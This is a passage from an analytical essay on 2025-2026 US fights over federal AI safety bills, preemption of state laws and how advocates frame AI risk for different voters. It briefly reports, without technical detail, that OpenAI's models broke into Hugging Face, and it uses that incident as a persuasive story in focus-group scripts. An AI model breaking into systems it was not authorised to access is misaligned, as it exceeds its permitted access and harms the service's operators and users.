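
Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, tried to divide these opponents. He and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that exempted some kinds of state law. The exemptions could have satisfied a senator who cared mainly about children without giving the unions anything. On June 30, the AFL-CIO told senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original. Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, in proposing to remove the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in July.

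The vote count overstates how much the senators agreed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that by then everyone had realized the ban didn't have the votes, and a senator who liked it had little to gain from defending it. But the allies' different reasons for opposing the ban did them no harm, because they all wanted a single clause removed and none of them had to say what should replace it.

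The same approach worked again that autumn, when supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill. The AFL-CIO opposed the attempt on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, and Congress left the provision out.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept some form of preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. They published the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before anyone introduces it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names two more Democrats and two more Republicans who joined them.

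The draft's main safety rules would apply to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to report serious incidents and let outside auditors check their work. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

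Auditing was the most ambitious part. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), each of these developers would hire a private verifier to judge whether it had reduced the risks enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the verifiers, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

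Licensing matters because developers pay their own auditors. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that auditors under Illinois's AI safety law will compete to give developers the least trouble, since the state lacks the expertise to police them. A federal licensing office could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. Bullock also noted that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if a verifier found a developer's precautions inadequate.

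In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on labor, copyright, privacy and civil rights would stay in force.

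### Who would have paid for the audits

The draft would help some groups and hurt others. Trahan's office confirmed that it would override California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A musician who suspects that a company trained a model on her songs could still sue for copyright infringement, but she would lose one way to find out whether it did. AI safety groups would also lose state laws, but they would get federal versions of the ones they cared about most.

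A simple comparison describes each group's choice. Let F be the value to the group of the new federal rules, and S the value of the state laws it would give up, including laws that states might otherwise pass later. The group should accept the trade when:

F > S

For the musician, F is close to zero and S includes AB 2013. An argument about catastrophic risk would change that only if it persuaded her to value the audits for their own sake.

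Parents had more trouble working out S. Many states regulate chatbots that children use, and a company might be able to obey such a law only by training its model differently. Bullock thought that courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. By the same reasoning, the draft might override chatbot laws, and Bullock considered it almost certain to override a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. The law firm DLA Piper disagreed about chatbots, concluding in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that state laws on companion bots would not be affected.

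In experiments by Tomz and Van Houweling, voters often gave vague candidates the benefit of the doubt. But organizations with lawyers had reason to be suspicious of the vague clause, because a judge would eventually decide what it meant, and the organizations could not withdraw their support afterwards.

### Who accepted the trade

Very few organizations accepted it. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group led by Brad Carson of Jobs and Democracy PAC. Carson called it a "generational mistake", and ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

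The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no" to the draft in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, calling it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. On June 18, Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In their letter, which Check My Ads published as *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, they called preemption "the heart of this proposal" and everything else "wrapping". An excerpt from CFA (2026), a consumer organization, shows that the groups wanted national rules to be a floor that states could build on, not a ceiling.

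Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split among Democrats. A House Democratic commission on AI refused to support the draft on the day it came out. Carson's super PAC had helped one of the commission's leaders, Valerie Foushee, through her primary in March. Her two co-leaders, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, took the same position she did, so her refusal doesn't show that the money influenced her. Republican leaders didn't embrace the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but wanted a committee chairman, not Obernolte, to write the bill. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition from industry groups.

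Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because of the laws it would keep states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He also warned opponents that without a law, officials would keep improvising as they had with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On June 12, the administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from the model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

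He predicted in his article that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or become neutral if the preemption covered only the subjects of the federal rules. He expected the same of other opponents, such as child safety advocates.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that kept the audits, left out the sections on education and the workforce, and narrowed the preemption. The table compares the two, using the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and, for the reporting deadlines, the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

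| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a licensed verifier | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws affected | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
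| End of preemption | After three years | None |

Developers below the top tier would still need an annual compliance audit if they had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days unless the secretary found that the danger remained.

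In the AI audit rule example, the bill partly settles the conflict between the progressive and the defense official over audit findings. Developers would publish a redacted audit report and send it to the Commerce Department, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who asks for it. The progressive would get a public document and the official would get redactions, though they could still disagree about how much to redact.

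Opinion moved roughly as Bullock had predicted. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption went too far, but called the new bill the best proposal so far. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan credits the narrower preemption for the change. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Anton Leicht, who had warned against building a broad AI safety movement, considered it "actually worth going for". Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it a step in the right direction but said important issues remained.

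Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office collected these comments in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* and had every reason to leave out critics. The collection includes no union, artists' group or well-known child safety organization. Some supporters also praised the bill for different reasons. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked it because it was "light-touch", as some safety advocates had feared it would be.

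In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start at once, while the market of private verifiers would take years to build. The preemption was also now permanent. Carson also criticized the rule that let a developer release a dangerous model if it judged that the benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which liked the bill better than ARI did, shared his concern about timing and wanted state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements were ready.

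The two sponsors explained the bill differently in the same press release, issued by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Obernolte stressed innovation, clear rules for developers and American leadership, while Trahan stressed responsible development and public confidence.

### Which agency should stop a dangerous model

Lieu, who had helped reject the June draft, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, the same week the FRONTIER Act was introduced. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the Kill Switch Act would require a way to shut down the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. But under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through orders from the Commerce Secretary. Congress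 would have to change at least one of the bills to pass both.

In a third proposal, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted a different agency, the Energy Department, to test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The supporters of all three bills feared catastrophes and had allies in both parties, so differences between the left's reasons and the right's can't explain the disagreement. But their ideas about the danger may have influenced which agency they chose. Trahan defended the Commerce Department because the public could watch its work, which might otherwise be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A legislator who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon might see secrecy as an advantage.

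### The Senate negotiations

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were close to proposing a separate bill in July when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. The bill seemed to revive after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week.

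They hadn't published the bill's text, so its known terms come from aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

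The senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the risk as a hoax but thought regulation should begin with the industry. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She made her concerns public the day before Gold reported that the bill was gaining momentum. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) appeared the day after that report.

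House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that any serious bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Some Democrats wanted far more than the negotiators did. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.

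### The letter of September 16

AI safety groups and their allies tried to influence the Senate bill with an open letter to its leaders (full text in ARI, 2026). In it, 20 organizations and five individuals set out the minimum they would expect from a federal law: binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and strong federal rules that serve as a floor, with states keeping the right to go further.

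The signers included AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June but was still a state legislator, signed in that role. He had a personal interest in the third demand because the federal law might override his own RAISE Act.

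No union or artists' group signed the letter. The ACLU and Humans First didn't sign either, nor did the Republican governors, though they may not have been invited. Those who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since it appeared only eight days after Coxon's resignation and some boards may not have had time to approve it.

The text's opening may help explain the unions' absence. It warns of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", the kind of language that Brian Merchant had said alienates some people on the labor left. The text also offers workers very little. It lists whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots as measures that deserve Congress's attention later, but doesn't mention jobs, wages or surveillance at work. The unions' absence therefore doesn't show whether the wording or the lack of an obvious benefit to them mattered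 more.

The letter calls for independent audits but doesn't specify whether government experts or private firms should do them, which the senators were arguing about. It also doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, although the Future of Life Institute had campaigned for one. Leaving out these difficult questions made the letter easier to sign, but senators could support all three demands and still be unable to agree on a bill.

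The letter's third demand was firmer than some signers' earlier positions. Public Knowledge had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It then signed the letter, which called freedom for the states part of the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. A group can reasonably ask the Senate for more than it would accept from the House, but a senator's staff could compare the two texts, as Miller's readers compared his speech with his forum post, and conclude that the minimum was negotiable.

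### What changed the groups' positions

The table shows each group's position on each provision. "Unknown" means no public position appears in the coverage and documents on these bills.

| Group | Broad preemption | Preemption of catastrophic-risk rules only | Mandatory independent audits | September letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Opposed in 2025 and 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No union signed |
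| Artists' groups | Actors' and musicians' unions opposed it in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None signed |
| States' rights conservatives | Opposed in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None signed |
| Child safety advocates | Opposed in 2025 and 2026 | Unknown | Common Sense Media in favor | Common Sense Media signed |
| ARI | Opposed | Opposed as written | In favor | Signed |
| Encode | Preferred the narrower version | A step in the right direction | In favor | Signed |
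| Public Knowledge | Opposed | Accepted in the FRONTIER Act | In favor | Signed |
| Obernolte and his Republican cosponsors | In favor | In favor | In favor | Not applicable |

Between June and July, Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the preemption clause but kept their arguments much the same. Public Knowledge switched sides, Bullock went from opposing the draft to praising the bill, and Carson, who had objected to preemption in general, now objected only to its timing, scope and permanence. Because the bill had changed more than the explanation of it, these shifts suggest that the disputes came from interests rather than framing. In terms of the earlier comparison, the sponsors had reduced S, the value of what these groups would give up.

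The experiment was flawed because the sponsors introduced the new bill in the same week that OpenAI admitted its models had broken into Hugging Face. The news probably made some groups keener on any federal law and so raised F. But it can't account for all of the change, because the opponents had cited preemption as their reason in June, and those who still had reservations in July cited specific clauses.

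Better framing also could not have settled the main disagreement. Obernolte wanted one national standard, and the signers of the June letter wanted states to be able to exceed it. On any given subject, a federal law either allows that or it doesn't, but legislators can divide the subjects between state and federal law, as the FRONTIER Act did, or change the dates, as Carson's criticism suggests. If they divided the subjects, the advocate in the audit example could truthfully promise a churchgoer that Texas can still protect children, and promise a business-minded official that one national rule will replace state rules on catastrophic risk.

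Framing may matter more in the columns with many unknowns. The FRONTIER Act would leave most workplace and copyright laws alone, so unions and artists had less to lose from it than from the June draft, but they also had little to gain. A union leader might support audits out of concern for the public, as many union members presumably would, if someone made the case without sounding like industry hype. Nobody seems to have tried this with the bill itself.

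### How far the alliance held

The groups mostly stayed allied when they could have gained by abandoning each other. The June draft gave ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI the audits they wanted but was worse for artists and possibly for parents. They turned it down, and Steinhauser gave child safety laws as one of his reasons. This is only weak evidence of loyalty, because AI safety groups also had selfish reasons to refuse. Congress had passed nothing on catastrophic risk, while three states had passed laws.

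The Future of Life Institute also supported labor groups. In May 2026, 40 organizations led by labor groups, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had been sent. This was a small favor, but the labor groups didn't have to endorse warnings about extinction to get it.

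On September 15, the day before the letter, Bannon and Sanders both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Trahan spoke there too, though many of the people she had disappointed in June belonged to the same alliance. She said her bill should "just be the start". On September 14, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had cited her work as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

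No ally is known to have publicly accused another of a bait-and-switch over these bills. They disagreed about published provisions, which they could read and criticize before deciding whom to support. The unions that did not sign the September letter may simply have had no reason to, and could still join a later campaign.

### After the November elections

The Senate talks produced no law before the election. On September 16, Everett and Gold reported that the time to act was nearly over (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By September 29, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The only AI measure Congress could plausibly still pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

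Democrats then won both chambers and will control them from January 3, 2027. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the answers don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction.

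AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer. In a letter published on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both men for a plan (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He listed the worries of young people looking for their first jobs, families with rising energy bills, farmers short of water and experts who fear a catastrophe. But his specific proposals mainly addressed the experts' worries: outside evaluation of AI, protection against cyber and biological risks, a new Senate committee, and perhaps a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. He named affordability as a priority but proposed nothing about water or first jobs.

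Van Hollen replied within days. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the harm their products cause, and a joint committee of both chambers. It also covers the costs of data centers. Two of the September letter's three demands have close counterparts in his plan. The third, freedom for the states, appears in neither Giella's account nor Hickenlooper's letter.

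Democrats will probably have to negotiate over preemption. Hickenlooper expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would still need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 Senate votes, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. In every round so far, Republican negotiators have asked for national rules that override state laws.

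In the next negotiation, Thune will no longer control the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell is in line to lead. She helped remove the ban in 2025 and stayed out of the talks in September, but she objects to preemption only when the federal standard is weak. If she offers Republicans a strong standard that overrides some state laws, AI safety groups will have to decide again whether to accept terms that give their allies nothing.

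## Testing one message on both sides

Any federal AI bill will need votes from both parties, and advocates could avoid most of the costs of tailoring if a single message persuaded both parties' voters. Some evidence suggests it could. In a survey that Travis M. wrote up for Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes psychology research, political alignment made no significant difference to people's overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. In Britain, *UK Compass* combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults and found that views of AI were broadly consistent across demographic groups.

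But people can share a worry and still respond differently to a speech about it. In summer 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests messages on focus groups, tried a script about AI risk on conservatives and liberals.

### The Engagious script

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it, then discuss it.

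The version that worked best had four steps. It began with problems people already notice: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy. Next came the story of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The third step looked ahead to people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and to AI that threatens humans on its own. The script then asked for six policies:

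- The Energy Department tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies can switch off an AI system in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, people supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. But the script didn't make the catastrophe seem plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people who run AI companies should know the risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps conservatives respected these three men less, or wondered why they would keep selling a product they thought could kill people.

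For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering. The story may have had an advantage over the executives because it described a real event, which could alarm listeners without their having to trust anyone's motives.

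The new script also compared AI risk with Hollywood science fiction before listeners could, and participants responded with references to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The claim that AI makes people dumber had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, so the new script used the argument that AI is dehumanizing instead. This argument did much better overall and was slightly more effective with liberals than with conservatives, though an advocate who relied on stereotypes might have used it only with church audiences.

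### How far to trust the tests

Engagious doesn't publish the size of its groups. Focus groups usually have about ten people, so if each round had one group of each kind, roughly 80 people took part. In a group of ten, one person turning the dial the other way changes the share in favor by ten percentage points. Tests this small can show which arguments people laugh at, but they can't show what share of conservatives the script would persuade.

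Engagious also changed several things between the rounds and didn't randomly assign people to the old or new script, so some of the improvement could come from the remark about Hollywood, the new passage on dehumanization or different participants. The Hugging Face story may have worked because it was vivid rather than because it was true. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which the most compelling narrative was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, which beat stories from real news reports.

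The groups met a month before President Trump called AI risk a hoax, so the script was never tested against his view, which conservatives may now know before an advocate starts talking. Some people also already know about the break-in. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported in October that fears of losing control of AI had suddenly entered the national conversation after it.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Opponents of AI regulation also attack the people who ask for it, as Humans First discovered, but the summary doesn't mention any test of such an attack.

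The summary doesn't name a sponsor, and there seems to be no public record of who paid for the tests. Engagious writes of "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the client probably wanted such a narrative, though this is a guess. A client could have influenced which scripts Engagious tested and which results it published. Advocates who use the script should find out who paid for the tests before an opponent does.

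### Where conservatives and liberals still differed

The shared script didn't remove every difference. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred the specific policies to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These objections are more alike than they seem, and a plan for independent enforcement might address part of both.

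Conservatives worried more than liberals that China or another country would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used this argument against a pause, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement instead. If larger samples confirm this, advocates may not need to tell conservatives that America must win the race. They could give conservatives the same message they give a peace group, and also explain how inspectors would catch China if it cheated.

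The six policies leave some hard choices unresolved. The script promises that states can pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, which people on both sides can accept. It doesn't specify what states may do once Congress has acted, a question that divided the groups that had opposed preemption together. Giving every audience the same message prevents contradictions, but that message can still be vague about the terms of a bill.

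### Calmer headlines for both sides

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, ran a larger and better controlled experiment to test whether changing a message for one side makes it less effective for the other. They took ten opinion headlines that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy, all from the liberal news channel MSNBC, and had an AI model rewrite each one. Participants saw some headlines in the original version and others in the rewritten version.

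In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotional words with milder synonyms. The 176 conservative participants trusted the new headlines no more than the old ones. In the second, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style that conservatives might find fair. One original headline was "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". The new version described the change as "viewed as permitting" discrimination, and separated its stated purpose from its alleged effects.

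This time, the 176 conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale. The 172 liberals also rated them more trustworthy, by 0.16 points, and saw no more bias against their own side than in the originals. Across both groups, people were slightly more willing to consider the writer's view.

The gains are small, and the headlines were about American politics in general, not AI. But the results suggest that a message can be made easier for one side to accept without alienating the other. This approach differs from moral reframing because the new headlines mostly used calmer language and attributed judgments to someone.

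They also claimed less. When other conservatives compared the two versions, they judged 38% of the time that the factual claims had changed. An advocate could weaken an AI warning in the same way, by replacing "AI could kill everyone" with "some experts are concerned about AI". People in both parties might trust the milder sentence more, but they wouldn't learn from it what the advocate believes.

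The study also gives campaigns reason to be cautious about testing messages on simulated voters. Feroz and Kunst had six AI models play the participants. In the first experiment, every model predicted gains that didn't occur, and in the second, three predicted a liberal backlash that didn't happen. A campaign that relied on those three might have written an unnecessary separate version for liberals.

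### Which harms move people to act

People may trust a message and still not call a senator. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults to compare how willing they were to act after reading about different AI harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

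The score of 14 is a position on an index that compares harms, so it doesn't mean 14% of people were willing to act on extinction. The trial shows which subjects moved British adults most, but the published scores aren't broken down by party. According to the essay, there is no representative American experiment of this kind. The British trial appears to be the study that Andrew Ng cited against AI safety groups.

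Earlier American advice pointed to different subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, reports a message test with 1,063 people. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The two tests' results are similar on extinction but differ on what should replace it. The tests also used different categories, and Social Change Lab had no separate one for children and AI companions.

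If the British ranking holds in the United States, the environment would be the strongest opening. But some AI safety advocates think activists exaggerate how much water data centers use, so to be honest they would have to leave that argument to people who believe it. They could still open with jobs or chatbots, which they do worry about.

Social Change Lab has been fairly open about its funding. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director sought $52,750 for message experiments in Britain and the United States, though it isn't clear whether that proposal led to the March trial. The director listed recent funders including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The lab's founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. These climate ties may raise doubts about the finding that the environment was most mobilizing,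 but the lab registered the trial's design in advance, which left less room to choose a convenient analysis afterward.

The lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the rewritten headlines gained trust by being less emotional. A calm warning might therefore get a respectful hearing from both parties without prompting any phone calls, while an angry one could prompt calls from people who already dislike its target. Miller's angry speech to conservatives blamed liberals. One way to keep some of the anger without dividing the parties is to direct it at a decision, such as releasing a chatbot to children without testing it.

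*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also offers evidence from outside the laboratory. About 300 people attended the largest protest the safety group PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since signing a petition takes much less time than attending a march. The Pennsylvanians also had a nearby project that they could stop, and they succeeded.

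### Does starting with jobs amount to a bait-and-switch?

An advocate who reads these results may decide to open with jobs or children and bring up extinction later. Opponents could call this a bait-and-switch and quote the firm Engagious, which planned to start from worries that people already had and then "harness that credibility" to make them take catastrophe seriously. A parent who read that quotation might feel that the opening about children had been a sales technique.

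The script's goal is in the open, because everyone hears about catastrophe before being asked to support the policies. Listeners who don't believe the warning can still decide whether they want the policies. The summary doesn't identify the sponsor.

The charge is harder to answer if the policies do little about the concerns that open the script. The table compares the two.

| Concern in the first step | Help from the six policies |
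|---|---|
| Jobs | None directly |
| Data centers | Citizens get more say over them |
| Harm to children | Only if federal testing or a state law covers it |
| Dehumanization | None directly |
| Privacy | Only if federal testing or a state law covers it |

Four of the six policies mainly address dangerous models: government tests, incident reports, an off switch and chip controls. A worker who supported the script because of its passage on jobs could fairly ask how the policies would help her. Engagious could fix this by adding a policy on jobs or by leaving jobs out. Leaving jobs out would probably make the script less popular, but its concerns would then match the policies it proposes.

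Supporters of starting with present harms can answer that laws often outgrow the case that prompted them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father campaigned after her death against the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. A coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death. Public concern over the case helped produce Britain's Online Safety Act, which set general duties for internet platforms, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. Testing and incident reporting for children's chatbots could similarly become a system that also detects catastrophic risks.

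Parents who supported the Online Safety Act got rules to protect children, and the later rules were added to those. It is less clear that one set of AI rules could provide both everyday safeguards and safeguards for the most advanced AI. The essay concedes that this overlap is its least proven claim.

### The case for saying the main fear

Some campaigners think searching for a better opening is a mistake. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker. In his view, people will treat extinction as embarrassing if advocates do, and are more likely to take it seriously if advocates present it as an obvious and serious danger.

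Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued more harshly in their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They say that people who privately want to stop the race to build superhuman AI but publicly ask for something milder are deceiving the public. In their view, this also harms other people's work, because the public and politicians can't coordinate against a danger if experts won't tell them how serious they think it is.

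Transformer reports that Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was asked about the AI safety community's mistakes and said outsiders found it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". If the community were candid about its motivations, outsiders would at least have less to guess about.

ControlAI's work with politicians is the best practical evidence on this side. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which otherwise argues against the approach, ControlAI's team of three used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly. The approach may not work as well on voters, because a politician can ask questions for half an hour while a voter may watch a video for only 20 seconds. There was also no comparison group of politicians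 who heard about jobs first, so some might have agreed without the extinction warnings.

A candid speaker can still choose words badly. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. Soares's advice to speak without embarrassment doesn't require such language, but strong beliefs about extinction can lead to strong language, and clips of it can spread as easily as any tailored message.

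### The case for starting from what people feel

Sherman now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, and he prefers to do it indirectly. He told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer gives the example of an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office job, nobody knows what the teenager does on ChatGPT, and a developer is building a data center behind the neighborhood school. Sherman argues that advocates should seek out people with any of these worries. He states his main fear openly, so opponents would find it hard to accuse him of hiding it.

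Alexander McCoy, then still at Humans First, called such worries the "symptoms". In his account, the disease is a small group of investors and executives who concentrate power without restraint, and people who fear extinction have been fighting the same disease. This makes present harms part of the argument instead of a way to get attention, but it works only for listeners who accept the diagnosis. Someone who thinks a carefully managed company could lose control of its AI by accident mainly fears something other than concentrated power.

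Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons people may resist a direct warning, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Many avoid thinking about their own death, and they find it hard to imagine a technology that improves faster and faster. Stories that move people to act need somebody to rescue, but extinction leaves no survivors. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship for online creators, is less pessimistic about the public. He told Transformer that he could explain the catastrophic threats to his parents, and that specialists make the threats hard to understand.

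In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that discussing one subject needn't distract people from the other, although advocates on both sides of this debate sometimes fear that it will. An advocate could therefore mention both in one conversation, as the August script did.

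Soares and Sherman disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Soares can accept a speech that discusses jobs, and Sherman wants listeners eventually to consider the risk of extinction. They would disagree most about an advocate who talked about jobs for a year and never mentioned extinction, or who mentioned it only after winning support.

### What evidence would decide

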